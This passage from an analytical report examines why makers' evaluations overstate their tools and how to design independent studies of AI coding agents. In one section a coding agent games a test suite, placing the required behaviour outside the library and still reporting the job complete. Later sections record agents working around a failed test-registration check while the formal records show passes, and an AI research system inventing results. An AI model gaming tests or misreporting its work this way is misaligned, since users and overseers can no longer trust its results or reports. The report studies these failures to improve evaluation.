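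The one exception among the individual languages was Kurdish, on which Gemini didn't favour itself. The experiment concentrated on languages in which models have had little training, because scores for widely used languages were too close to perfect for a bias to show. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, but not equally for every model. Xu and colleagues say a strong model can still rank much weaker ones reliably, because the difference in quality outweighs the bias. Four of the five researchers work at Google, whose Gemini showed the least bias of the three models.

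Researchers also found self-bias in open-ended chat, but they didn't test programming. Whether a program runs is less a matter of taste than whether a translation is good. The risk of self-bias is probably greatest when a model judges whether code is readable or a request has been met. Toolmakers can check for it by having people, or a model from another family, score a sample of the same work.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

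Even sound tests written by people can give misleading results if the agent can run them while it works. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. They prepared 222 tests of how the table should behave and ran the agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12 it could run them and see the names of those it failed, but not their code.

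Without the tests, the agent delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With them, its libraries passed 221 or 222 in 11 of the 12 runs. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

The near-perfect scores hid a serious failure. The tests had to run on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use the library, but in 7 of the 12 runs the agent put at least some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration, while the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, and the agent still reported the job as complete. Five of the seven runs used GPT-5.5 and two used Claude. In some of these runs, the instructions explicitly described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

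Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz confirmed the fault by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In a Claude run whose demonstration did use the library, the same change caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this failure is. But the three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they had little reason to invent a failure in their company's product. A reader who sees a near-perfect score should ask whether the agent could run the scoring tests while it worked, and whether anyone has used the result for its intended purpose. For a library, that means writing a new program that depends on it.

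## How much better tools look when their makers test them

Makers can favour their own tool through the tasks, the operator, the baseline or the scoring, but knowing this doesn't tell a reader how much their results are inflated. Researchers can measure this developer effect only where makers and outsiders have both tested the same kind of product many times. Four fields have enough studies for a comparison, and in all four the makers' results were better.

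| Field | Measure | Makers' studies | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that advises doctors | Share of trials that succeeded | 74% | 28% |
| Instruments that predict violence | Diagnostic odds ratio | 6.22 | 3.08 |
| School programmes | Average effect within the same programme | 1.7 times the independent figure | – |
| Methods for processing biological data | Share of comparisons won by the newer method | 94.7% | 64.3% |

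### Software that advises doctors

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials of programs that compare a patient's details with stored medical knowledge and advise the doctor, for example on a drug dose or an overdue vaccination. Ninety-seven of the trials measured what doctors and other practitioners did. The review counted a trial as a success if the program statistically significantly improved at least half of the outcomes measured.

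Of the 69 trials whose authors had also built the software, 51 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 18 whose authors had not. Another ten trials fell into neither group. After adjustment for trial quality, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 6.6 times as high when the authors had built the software. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.7 to 26.7, mainly because so few trials were independent.

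Garg and colleagues had listed authorship as a possible influence before they analysed the data, so they did not pick it out after seeing the results. But they did not match trials of the same program, so the makers may have been testing better software. Garg and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the makers' enthusiasm, better technical support, biased assessment and the selective publication of successes. Most of the programs were "home grown", which makes this field the closest of the four to dogfooding.

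### Instruments that predict violence

Psychiatric hospitals and prisons use standard checklists to judge how likely a person is to offend. Across nine common instruments, researchers have pooled 104 samples with 30,165 people in total, though the main comparison could use only 94 of the samples. The diagnostic odds ratio measures how well an instrument separates people who later offend from people who don't:

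DOR = (odds of a moderate or high rating among people who later offended) / (the same odds among people who did not)

An instrument that is no better than guessing has a ratio of 1. Suppose an instrument gives a moderate or high rating to a third of the people who never offend. It would give that rating to about 61% of those who do offend if its ratio were 3.08, as in the independent studies, and to about 76% if its ratio were 6.22, as in the designers' studies.

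Only 12 of the 104 samples came from an instrument's designers, and they covered a different mix of instruments from the 92 independent samples. Three of the 12 were for a domestic violence instrument that was used in only one independent sample. A personality checklist was used in 21 independent samples but in none of the designers' samples. The designers' advantage was no longer quite statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed. It also lost significance when the analysis counted people rated "moderate" as low risk, and when it counted an instrument's translators as its designers.

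So the doubling is less solid than the narrow uncertainty ranges (4.68 to 8.26 for designers, 2.45 to 3.88 for everyone else) make it look. The finding on disclosure is firmer. Twenty-five of the studies had a designer or translator as an author, and none declared this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such declarations.

### School programmes

A comparison is fairer when makers and outsiders have tested the same product. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US collection of education research, has both kinds of study for some school programmes. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared them in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*. They found that within the same programme, average effects, measured in standard deviations, were 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study.

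According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site that covered a 2019 draft, the analysis included 73 studies by developers and 96 independent ones, but only 18 programmes had both kinds. The draft put the gap between the two kinds of study for those programmes at about 80%. Rebecca Wolf often had to ask researchers who had funded their work, because they had not disclosed it in their papers.

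Other features of a study can also inflate its results. *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (Best Evidence Encyclopedia, 2021) summarises a review of 645 education studies. The review found effects about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, and about twice as large in small trials as in large ones. A small, published study by a developer might therefore report a large effect mainly because it is small and published. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for such features and still found the gap, though they could adjust only for what the studies recorded.

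### Methods for processing biological data

The closest field to AI tools is computational biology, where the product is software and is usually tested against rival software. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* examines methods for cleaning raw data from a chip that reads chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA.

Suppose a paper introduces method B and compares it with an older method, A. Later, somebody else introduces method C and compares it with both. The makers of C want C to win, but they have no stake in whether A or B does better, so their paper contains a neutral comparison of A and B. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* collects such cases from 27 papers, along with studies that introduced no method. Because both kinds of comparison include the same two methods, the makers'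 choice of a weak rival can't explain the difference in results.

The newer methods won 18 of 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced them. In later neutral papers, the same methods won 49.5 of 77 comparisons against the same rivals, counting ties as half. A method no better than its rivals should win half the time, so the newer methods tended to be better, but by much less than their makers' papers suggested. The makers' near-perfect record is consistent with the self-assessment trap.

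The survey was meant as an illustration, and its search for papers was not systematic. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from a method's makers and sometimes had to interpret ambiguous graphs. A narrow win counted as much as a large one. Because the same papers and methods recur in the data, the researchers could not calculate an uncertainty range.

### Why the four gaps don't make one discount

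A reader cannot combine these figures into a single discount, such as halving every maker's result, because the four measures are on different scales. A success rate depends on a cut-off, and a modest change in the underlying effects can push many trials across it.

A simplified version of the medical trials shows that success rates can differ by more than average effects do. In this version, each trial measures one outcome, all trials are equally precise, and a trial succeeds if its measured effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero (the usual threshold for statistical significance). An average true effect of 1.38 standard errors would then produce successes in 28% of trials, and an average of 2.60 would produce successes in 74%. The success rate is 2.6 times as high even though the average effect is only 1.9 times as large.

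The same data can give different gaps depending on what is counted. The survey of biological methods found a gap of 30 percentage points when it counted each paper's overall ranking. When it counted each separate test within a paper instead, the newer methods won 83.2% of the makers' comparisons and 61.2% of the neutral ones, a gap of 22 points.

The definition of a maker also varies between fields. A school programme's developer may only have paid for the study, whereas the medical researchers had built the software themselves. An average over the four fields would mix financial interest with authorship, and neither is quite the same as running the tool on one's own work.

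Another problem with dividing by a fixed number is that it can never turn a benefit into zero or harm. If makers report that their tool saves 30% of working time, dividing by 1.7 gives about 18%. But if the tool is useless and the result came entirely from a lucky choice of tasks, the right answer is zero. Reconnecting Youth, an American programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, had good results in its developers' study, but independent evaluators later found that it increased harmful behaviour.

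These four fields are also not a random sample. People tend to look for a developer effect where they already suspect one, and criminology has examples that point the other way. The comparisons give us reason to expect makers' results to be too high, often by a lot, but they don't show how much to correct the results for any particular tool.

### Bias or better implementation

Makers can reply that their results are better because they use the product properly. Criminologists have debated this explanation at length. Twelve earlier reviews of crime-reduction programmes and similar treatments checked whether effects were larger when evaluators had influence over how the treatment was delivered, and 11 found that they were. A 2005 analysis of 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending found the same pattern.

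Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, set out the two usual explanations for why programmes look better when their developers are involved. On the "high fidelity" view, the programmes work better because people are more likely to carry them out correctly. On the "cynical" view, developers skew the analysis towards success. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, concluded that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias, and pointed out that if one exists, nobody can estimate a programme's true effect without knowing roughly how large the bias is.

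There is evidence for the high fidelity view. A review of more than 500 studies of prevention programmes concluded that well-implemented programmes had effects two to three times as large as poorly implemented ones. That difference could account for a gap of 1.7 if developers nearly always implement their programmes well and outsiders nearly always implement them badly. The original trials of Project ALERT, a school programme against drug use, found that it reduced smoking and marijuana use when teachers delivered it. An independent trial that used outside leaders found no effect overall, but a follow-up analysis found effects in groups whose adult leaders were conscientious, sociable and confident. The evaluators looked at the leaders' personalities only after finding no overall effect, so this result is promising but does not confirm the high fidelity view.

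Reconnecting Youth is much harder to explain this way. In the independent evaluation, the harm grew as the programme was implemented more faithfully. If poor implementation had been hiding a benefit, better implementation should have reduced the harm. The original study also had a serious flaw. Far more people refused to join the programme group than the comparison group, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

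Reviewers have also looked for signs that better implementation explains the gap in the other fields. Garg and colleagues expected trials that described user training or pilot testing to succeed more often, but found no such association. In the research on violence, training in the use of an instrument did not account for the designers' advantage either. Both checks are crude, because a paper may leave out training that took place, and only 37 of the 104 violence samples reported any.

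In 2008 Blair and colleagues examined three instruments for predicting offending and found that scores had an average correlation with later offending of 0.37 in studies by the instruments' designers and 0.28 in other studies. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of the three, disputed that there was a gap to explain and re-analysed the research on their own instruments. They added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples, and measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. By that measure, designers and outsiders got similar results.

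Removing duplicate samples and adding unpublished work were both improvements. But Harris, Rice and Quinsey ran no statistical test of the difference, and they were assessing their own objectivity. The larger analysis of nine instruments later found a significant gap in journal articles but not in unpublished work. This can't settle whether including unpublished work explains their result, because the analysis had only two unpublished samples from designers, and these gave an even higher odds ratio than the published ones.

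#### Results that nobody sees

Some of the developer effect may arise after the research is finished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to "bury" disappointing results. Governments and foundations that fund independent studies usually expect a report whatever the outcome, while a company can decide not to release a study it commissioned. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers may call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

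Choosing which trials to publish can by itself inflate a result. Suppose five equally careful trials of one programme find effects of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.10 standard deviations. The average effect is 0.10, but if the developer publishes only the best three trials, the published average is 0.20.

Better implementation could explain part of the difference between the published results, but not why other results are missing. Wolf and colleagues say it is unclear from the evidence why the gap exists. They do argue against one innocent explanation, that developers happen to evaluate the more effective programmes. The comparison within the same programme makes that unlikely, though a developer could still choose schools where the programme is easy to deliver.

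#### Bias in the other direction

Sherman and Strang object that independent evaluators can be biased too. An outsider may want to expose a popular programme or expect a negative result to attract more attention. They also point out that developers sometimes make a special effort to look for harm in their own work.

Their main example is restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed. Independent evaluators analysed eight of 12 randomised trials, and those eight showed more benefit than the four the developers analysed. In Canberra, Sherman and Strang themselves judged that only one of four trials had reduced repeat offending. In seven later British trials that independent evaluators analysed, offenders had 27% fewer reconvictions.

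This is a useful but imperfect counterexample. The 27% figure comes from an analysis that Sherman suggested after reading the evaluators' draft, because he thought their measure, whether people reoffended at all, was biased against showing success. Counting how often they reoffended may well have been the better choice, but it means that a developer suggested the analysis behind the independent evaluation's most favourable number. Sherman and Strang disclose this themselves while arguing that "developer" and "independent evaluator" are hard to tell apart. By their own account, they had been both, and earlier reports on the trials included almost none of the details.

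Eisner was also involved in the dispute, since he had run an independent trial of Triple P, one of the parenting programmes in question. Eisner, Nagin and colleagues later reported further findings that differed from those of developers and distributors.

*Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?* (Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel, 2012) examined 42 studies of policing strategies. Effects were not larger when evaluators were more involved, for example by helping to design the strategy or solve problems in carrying it out. Welsh and colleagues take this as evidence against the cynical view. The result also fits poorly with the high fidelity view, because evaluators who improved the implementation should have seen larger effects. Police researchers usually have no product to sell, so the result may not apply to companies that do.

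#### An observation that would separate them

To tell the two explanations apart, a study must separate running the product from judging it. Suppose makers and outsiders each run an AI agent on the same 40 tasks, and each group then scores all the results without knowing who produced them. The invented numbers below show how many tasks each group would count as successes.

| | Makers score | Outsiders score |
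|---|---|---|
| **Makers run the agent** | 32 | 26 |
| **Outsiders run the agent** | 24 | 18 |

An ordinary comparison would show only the gap of 14 tasks between the makers' 32 and the outsiders' 18. In the table, the makers' runs succeed on eight more tasks whichever group scores them, so eight of the 14 come from using the agent better and the other six from more generous scoring. The high fidelity view would be right about this tool if the whole gap came from who ran the agent, and the cynical view would be right if it all came from who scored the runs. Both groups would also have to commit to publishing before they began, to rule out withheld results.

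None of the four comparisons could divide the gap like this, because in most of their studies the same team did everything. My-side bias and skilled use probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between fields. In computational biology, for instance, there are no teachers or police officers to motivate, so better implementation can only mean things like choosing better settings.

A buyer who lacks the makers' skill should expect something like the independent result, whether the makers' better results come from skill or from generous scoring. Someone deciding whether to buy a tool may therefore not need to know how much each contributes. It matters when the buyer decides what to do next, because training might close the part of the gap that comes from skill but not the part that comes from generous scoring.

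### The dispute over defect prediction

Software engineering has a well-known dispute about how much researchers affect the results of their studies. It concerns programs that predict which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. These programs use a classifier, an algorithm that learns from past bugs to sort code into "probably faulty" and "probably fine". Many researchers have run experiments to find the best classifier.

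In 2014 Shepperd, Bowes and Hall pooled 600 results from 42 of these studies, by 23 research groups, and calculated how much of the variation in accuracy was associated with each feature of a study. The research group accounted for 31.0%, the data set for 11.2%, the kind of measurements taken from the code for 5.2%, and the classifier for 1.3% (figures reprinted in Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, 2017, *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”*). Knowing which group had run an experiment was therefore far more useful for predicting its result than knowing which classifier it tested, even though the classifiers were the subject of the experiments.

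Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh, Hassan and Matsumoto replied in 2016 that research groups tend to reuse the same data sets and measurements. If one group always works with easy data, its good results will look like an effect of the group. To hold the data constant, they looked only at experiments on Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. Shepperd and colleagues answered that this left just 21% of the results, and repeated the analysis with a larger family of NASA data sets.

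| Results analysed | Number of results | Research groups | Variation explained by group | Variation explained by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 23 | 31.0% | 1.3% |
| Eclipse only | 126 | 7 | 3.6% | 2.4% (not significant) |
| NASA only | 351 | 14 | 21.2% | 4.9% |

In the Eclipse results, the choice of measurements mattered most, at 17.8%. The critics were right that the original figure depended partly on the order of the features in the analysis. When two features overlap, this kind of analysis credits the shared part to whichever comes first, and Shepperd and colleagues had put the research group first.

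Their own figures let us calculate how much the research group explains once the data set is accounted for. Alone, the data set explains 31.0% of the variation, as does the research group. Together they explain 31.0 + 11.2 = 42.2%. If all the variation they share is attributed to the data set, the research group adds only 42.2 − 31.0 = 11.2%, which is about a third of the headline figure but still several times the classifier's 1.3%.

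The finding that the group matters more than the classifier therefore still holds, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It also cannot be read as a developer effect, because the analysis did not record whether a group had invented the classifier it was testing. Groups may get different results because they differ in expertise or in how they prepare data. The dispute does show that experiments by different people can disagree even when they use the same algorithm.

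### AI tools that makers and outsiders have both tested

No one seems to have measured how much better AI tools look when their makers test them. Both makers and outsiders have tried a few well-known tools, but these are single cases, and the best-documented ones involve systems that are now outdated.

Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. It reported that Devin had resolved 79 of 570 SWE-bench tasks (13.9%) without help, compared with about 2% for the best earlier system. It also published videos of Devin completing whole jobs. In January 2025, three people at the research company Answer.AI described a month of trying Devin on 20 tasks of their own. Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and gave inconclusive results on the other three. The testers could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

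Three successes in 20 is 15%, almost the same as the rate Cognition had reported, though many readers took this result as a refutation of Cognition's claims. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks and the version of Devin were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. But it suggests that the benchmark score was not misleading. The videos were more likely to give false hope, because they showed successes without the failures.

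Devin has changed a lot since then. Late in 2025 Cognition reported that customers were merging 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Merge decisions by customers are a more independent measure than a demonstration, but Cognition counted them, and customers chose which tasks to give Devin.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist in August 2024. It was meant to do machine learning research from start to finish, proposing an idea, programming the experiments and writing the paper, for about $15 per paper. Sakana reported that some papers were good enough for a leading conference, according to an automated reviewer it had also built.

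Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the system independently in 2025. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of programming errors. It judged familiar ideas to be new, and its papers had a median of only five references and sometimes contained invented results. The researchers still considered it a remarkable step that a system could produce a complete paper for so little money and a few hours of human work. They tested it on their own subject, recommender systems, so some of the difference between their results and Sakana's may come from the unfamiliar field rather than from Sakana's generosity in judging its own system.

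In 2025 Sakana sought a stricter test by submitting three papers written by a new version of its system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. However, Sakana's staff chose which papers to submit, and workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference does.

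The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in 2026 is a more recent case, but outsiders tested the compiler without rerunning the agents. In the other two cases, the outsiders changed the tasks, the operators and the scoring together, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. Such cases may also exaggerate the gap, because outsiders have much less to write about when a heavily advertised tool works as promised.

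## Designing a study that reaches beyond the makers

A team that wants to know whether its tool helps other people can remove some of the bias itself, but needs outsiders to remove the rest. The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the team can take the first six alone.

| Step | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the tool and protocol | Improving the tool on the tasks that count | The frozen version may already suit those tasks |
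| Register the analysis in advance | Choosing the measure or stopping point after seeing results | The registered plan may favour the tool |
| Take every task from a fixed list | Skipping tasks the tool would fail | The list may suit the tool |
| Assign tasks at random to tool or baseline | Giving the tool the easier tasks | Operators may try harder with the tool |
| Hide from scorers which is which | Marking the tool's work generously | The criteria may favour the tool |
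| Publish all logs and failures | Reporting only the good runs | Choices made before logging began |
| Get tasks from outside | Testing only on the makers' kind of work | The makers' skill with the tool |
| Give outside operators only the documentation | The makers' unwritten knowledge | Outsiders may use the tool badly |
| Let outsiders set the criteria and score | Criteria made to fit the tool | Scorers may want to please whoever pays them |
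| Leave the whole study to a neutral team | The makers' control over design and publication | The neutral team's own preferences |

### What makers can do alone

The makers can freeze the tool with almost no effort by keeping the program, prompts, settings and language model the same from the first run that counts to the last. The model is the hardest to keep unchanged, because it usually runs on a supplier's servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two suppliers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to record the supplier, the model version and the exact version of the test code. Makers who find a serious fault halfway through can fix it and start again.

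To register an analysis, makers deposit a dated plan where they can't edit it. The plan should give the main measure, the number of tasks, the stopping rule, and how they will count abandoned runs. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators draft the report of results before they start work on the model. Writing a draft with blanks for the numbers makes a team decide in advance what it will write if the tool loses.

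Plans sometimes have to change. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would allow this if evaluators record and justify each change and the report separates planned tests from later exploration. Registration can't stop a team from rehearsing the whole study in private and registering it once the tool is sure to win, so the team should also state in the plan how many earlier runs it did.

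A fixed list works only if the makers have not already tuned the tool on it. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, advises researchers with a new method to state which data sets qualify, report the results for all of them, and not look at the final test data until the method is finished. The criteria should match the tool's intended use, so a tool for large, old codebases should be tested on large, old codebases.

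NAAIMES suggests reserving two to five items for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 tasks, that leaves at most 30 for the final test, too few to reliably detect even a fairly large benefit. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a maker with a short list should use a smaller share of it for tuning.

Random assignment is more of a burden than the earlier steps, because the team has to do about half of its tasks without the tool. The makers should define each task before it is assigned, as in METR's trial. If the tool is an agent that works without human help, they can instead run both it and its rival on every task. A person can't fairly do the same task with and without the tool, because they would already know the answer the second time.

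Scorers should receive the finished work without names, logs or telltale comments. An AI system's style may still give it away, so the makers can ask the scorers to guess which results came from the tool. If half the results came from the tool and the scorers guess right far more than half the time, the blinding failed and the paper should report that.

Publishing everything takes little extra work if the team has kept intervention logs, though the team may have to remove customers' code first. NAAIMES recommends labelling every log as debugging, development or final test. If the operator applies the label when the run starts, nobody can relabel a failed final test as debugging afterwards.

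### Nineteen lenses and one frozen instrument

Moreira's experiment on IACDM, the eight-phase procedure for writing software with AI, shows how far one maker can get with these steps. In one phase, the model critiques its own design through up to nineteen "lenses", each used to look for one kind of weakness, such as poor resilience or harm to people. Moreira tested whether the lenses find different defects. There was reason to doubt that they would, because replications of a similar technique for human reviewers had found no significant difference between the assigned perspectives.

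Moreira registered the analysis plan and then completed twelve small projects on a single version of the software, choosing their subjects so that every optional lens would apply to at least three projects. Moreira excluded another seven projects and published the reasons. Most had run on a version whose faults Moreira then fixed, so including them would have mixed two versions.

The model reported 1,100 findings, which it grouped into 1,029 distinct defects. Every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, and the average overlap was 11%. The two lenses that Moreira had predicted would overlap most shared no defects.

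These results depend on who decides that two findings describe the same defect, so three other evaluators repeated the grouping blind. Moreira removed the lens names, replaced identifiers that would have revealed them, shuffled the findings and deleted the earlier groupings. Even when Moreira merged every pair that any evaluator had merged, 668 defects remained, and each lens had found some that no other lens had. Two of the evaluators appear to have been versions of the same language model, so the evaluators were not fully independent of one another.

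The test was also easy to pass. A lens would have failed only if other lenses had found every defect it found, and Moreira concedes that this would almost never happen. The study had no control lens either. A language model asked twice to find faults in a design will probably name some new ones the second time, so running one lens twice under two names would have shown how many of the "exclusive" defects came from asking again.

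The logs were at least as informative as the main result. In 4 of the 12 projects, the software failed to register test runs that had taken place. The agents got around the block by giving it the output of real test runs, and they disclosed this. But the formal records for those projects list the tests as passed and don't mention the fault, so a reader with only those records would think the check had worked in all 12 projects.

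#### Mechanism before outcome

The experiment did not test whether IACDM produces better software than simply prompting a model. Moreira defends studying "mechanism before outcome" because, if the lenses had proved redundant, the critique phase would have needed rebuilding, and a study of the method's benefits would have measured a version that was about to change. Moreira also argues that the author had to be the operator at this stage, because an outsider could not have told a legitimate refusal by the software from a malfunction. Moreira plans to use independent operators in the next stage.

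The argument about operators is stronger. The experiment produced a list of fourteen corrections to the software, and outsiders would have wasted time on a check that failed in a third of the projects.

The argument about redundant lenses is persuasive only if an outcome study takes a lot of work. The twelve projects took 37 hours, including pauses, so building a dozen comparable projects by direct prompting might have added another working week. A comparison run by the maker would have been weak evidence, but it could have changed the plan, because there would have been little reason to study how nineteen lenses overlap if direct prompting had done just as well. Moreira's order makes sense for the study with outside operators, but it's a poor reason to have no baseline at all.

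An outcome study would also have to treat the discarded projects differently. Moreira dropped two of the seven projects because an instruction had failed to change the agent's behaviour. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a test of the lenses, but a test of whether the method works should probably count them as failures.

### Bringing in outsiders

Tasks are usually the easiest kind of outside help to get. A maker could ask ten prospective users to each send their next ten bug reports, unedited. A stricter version keeps the tasks secret until the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind data sets.

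Outsiders who supply the tasks may still have little control over the evaluation. In a 2025 test of AI agents by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models.

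Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. They found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the study's idea of independence includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. The finding still suggests that outside operators could take the cheap precaution of buying their own subscription instead of accepting free credits that the makers can withdraw.

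Operators who work from the documentation should get the same help as any customer. If they can message the makers whenever they get stuck, the makers are partly running the tool. Researchers can find gaps in the documentation by logging the operators' questions to customer support. Training half of the operators and comparing them with the rest would show how much of the makers' skill can be taught.

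Outside scorers should write the criteria as well as apply them, preferably before they see any results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessment can be used to confirm a developer's own evaluations and to add independent methods. Independent methods are needed because repeating the makers' test can expose mistakes in their figures but can't show whether they chose a flattering test.

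### The conditions for a neutral comparison

A neutral comparison takes the remaining decisions away from the makers. Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for one:

- The article is mainly about the comparison and doesn't set out to introduce a promising new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Somebody who published a new method six months ago is less neutral than somebody who has often used several of the methods as a consultant.
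- The authors choose the criteria, methods and data sets rationally. Ideally, they draw the data sets as a sample from the whole field of use.

By this standard, a paper that introduces a new tool doesn't provide a fully neutral comparison of two older ones. The researchers probably gave neither much attention and may have underestimated both.

*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to staff a neutral comparison. The team can be about equally familiar with every method, which reflects typical independent use. Or it can include the makers of every method, so that each runs under the best conditions, and report which makers declined. A buyer of AI tools without specialist staff should look for a comparison by equally familiar outsiders, while one who plans to hire experts may learn more from a comparison in which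 every maker took part.

Neutral researchers have preferences too. Boulesteix and colleagues consider it inevitable that a team's past experience and technical skill influence which methods it includes, and they want authors to acknowledge this. They also point out that comparisons often use no more than 10 to 15 data sets, which is probably too few because results vary so much between them. A neutral study can therefore rank the wrong tool first by chance, even if it treats every tool fairly.

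### Who controls the outsiders

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical independence:** the people doing the checking did not develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools.
- **Managerial independence:** a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' permission.
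- **Financial independence:** the developers do not control the budget, so they can't stop the work by cutting off the money.

Makers can hire testers who did not build the tool and still control the rest of the study. For example, a company that hires two freelance programmers to test its coding agent can choose the tasks, see the results first and end the contract after a week of poor results.

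Financial independence is probably the hardest kind to arrange, because often only the makers care enough to pay. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's market for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the evaluators. A small toolmaker has no such fund, but it can pay the full fee in advance and give up any right to block publication.

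### Standards for outside evaluators of AI

Current standards for outside evaluators mainly concern the safety of powerful AI models, but much of what they require would suit a study of a coding tool. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings
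- enough computing power to repeat tests and explore
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. A three-day trial of a coding agent, under a contract that lets its makers edit the report, would probably fail AEF-1's requirements on both time and editorial control.

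*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside an AI company have their access rights settled before the review begins. This makes it harder for the company to restrict access once the evaluators find something worrying. The paper also warns that too much company control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine the review.

Some of these ideas are entering the law. Illinois passed an act in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 by competent, financially independent auditors. California followed in September with official recognition for verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers don't have to use them. The rules are less settled in Europe, where the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June what independence and qualifications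 to expect of outside evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are still no institutions or agreed criteria for certifying AI evaluators. A reader who sees "independent" in a report therefore has to check who paid, who chose the tasks and who could have stopped publication.

### What independence costs

Outsiders may get poor results because they use the tool badly. NAAIMES warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't find the prompts and settings that bring out its abilities. It advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences.

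Comparing an outside evaluator's scores with the makers' is a good way to find a broken installation, but it could also undo the independence of the study. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until the scores agree will tend to reproduce the makers' result, including any exaggeration in it. NAAIMES largely avoids this by running the check on the exploratory tasks, which don't count toward the final score. The same precaution would work for a coding tool. The makers could inspect the outsiders' installation and a few practice runs, then have no further contact until the study ends.

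Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that many outside evaluators of AI share professional and social circles with AI companies' staff and hold similar views about AI's risks. A team that includes both enthusiasts and sceptics may help, especially if they agree on the criteria before seeing any results.

### Separating the tasks from the operators

If outsiders find a smaller benefit than the makers did, the cause could be the tasks, the operators or both. A two-by-two design can separate them. In the invented example below, makers and outsiders each work on both sets of tasks, with random assignment to the tool or the baseline. The same blinded outside scorers grade all the work.

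| Operators and tasks | Success with the tool | Success with the baseline | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers on their own tasks | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Makers on outside tasks | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Outsiders on the makers' tasks | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Outsiders on outside tasks | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

The benefit falls by 15 points between the top row and the bottom. Averaging over both groups of operators gives the part that comes from the tasks, and averaging over both sets of tasks gives the part that comes from the operators:

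Tasks: ½ × [(20 − 15) + (10 − 5)] = 5 points

Operators: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (15 − 5)] = 10 points

Two-thirds of the lost benefit therefore comes from the change of operators. These makers should improve their documentation or training before they worry about the range of tasks.

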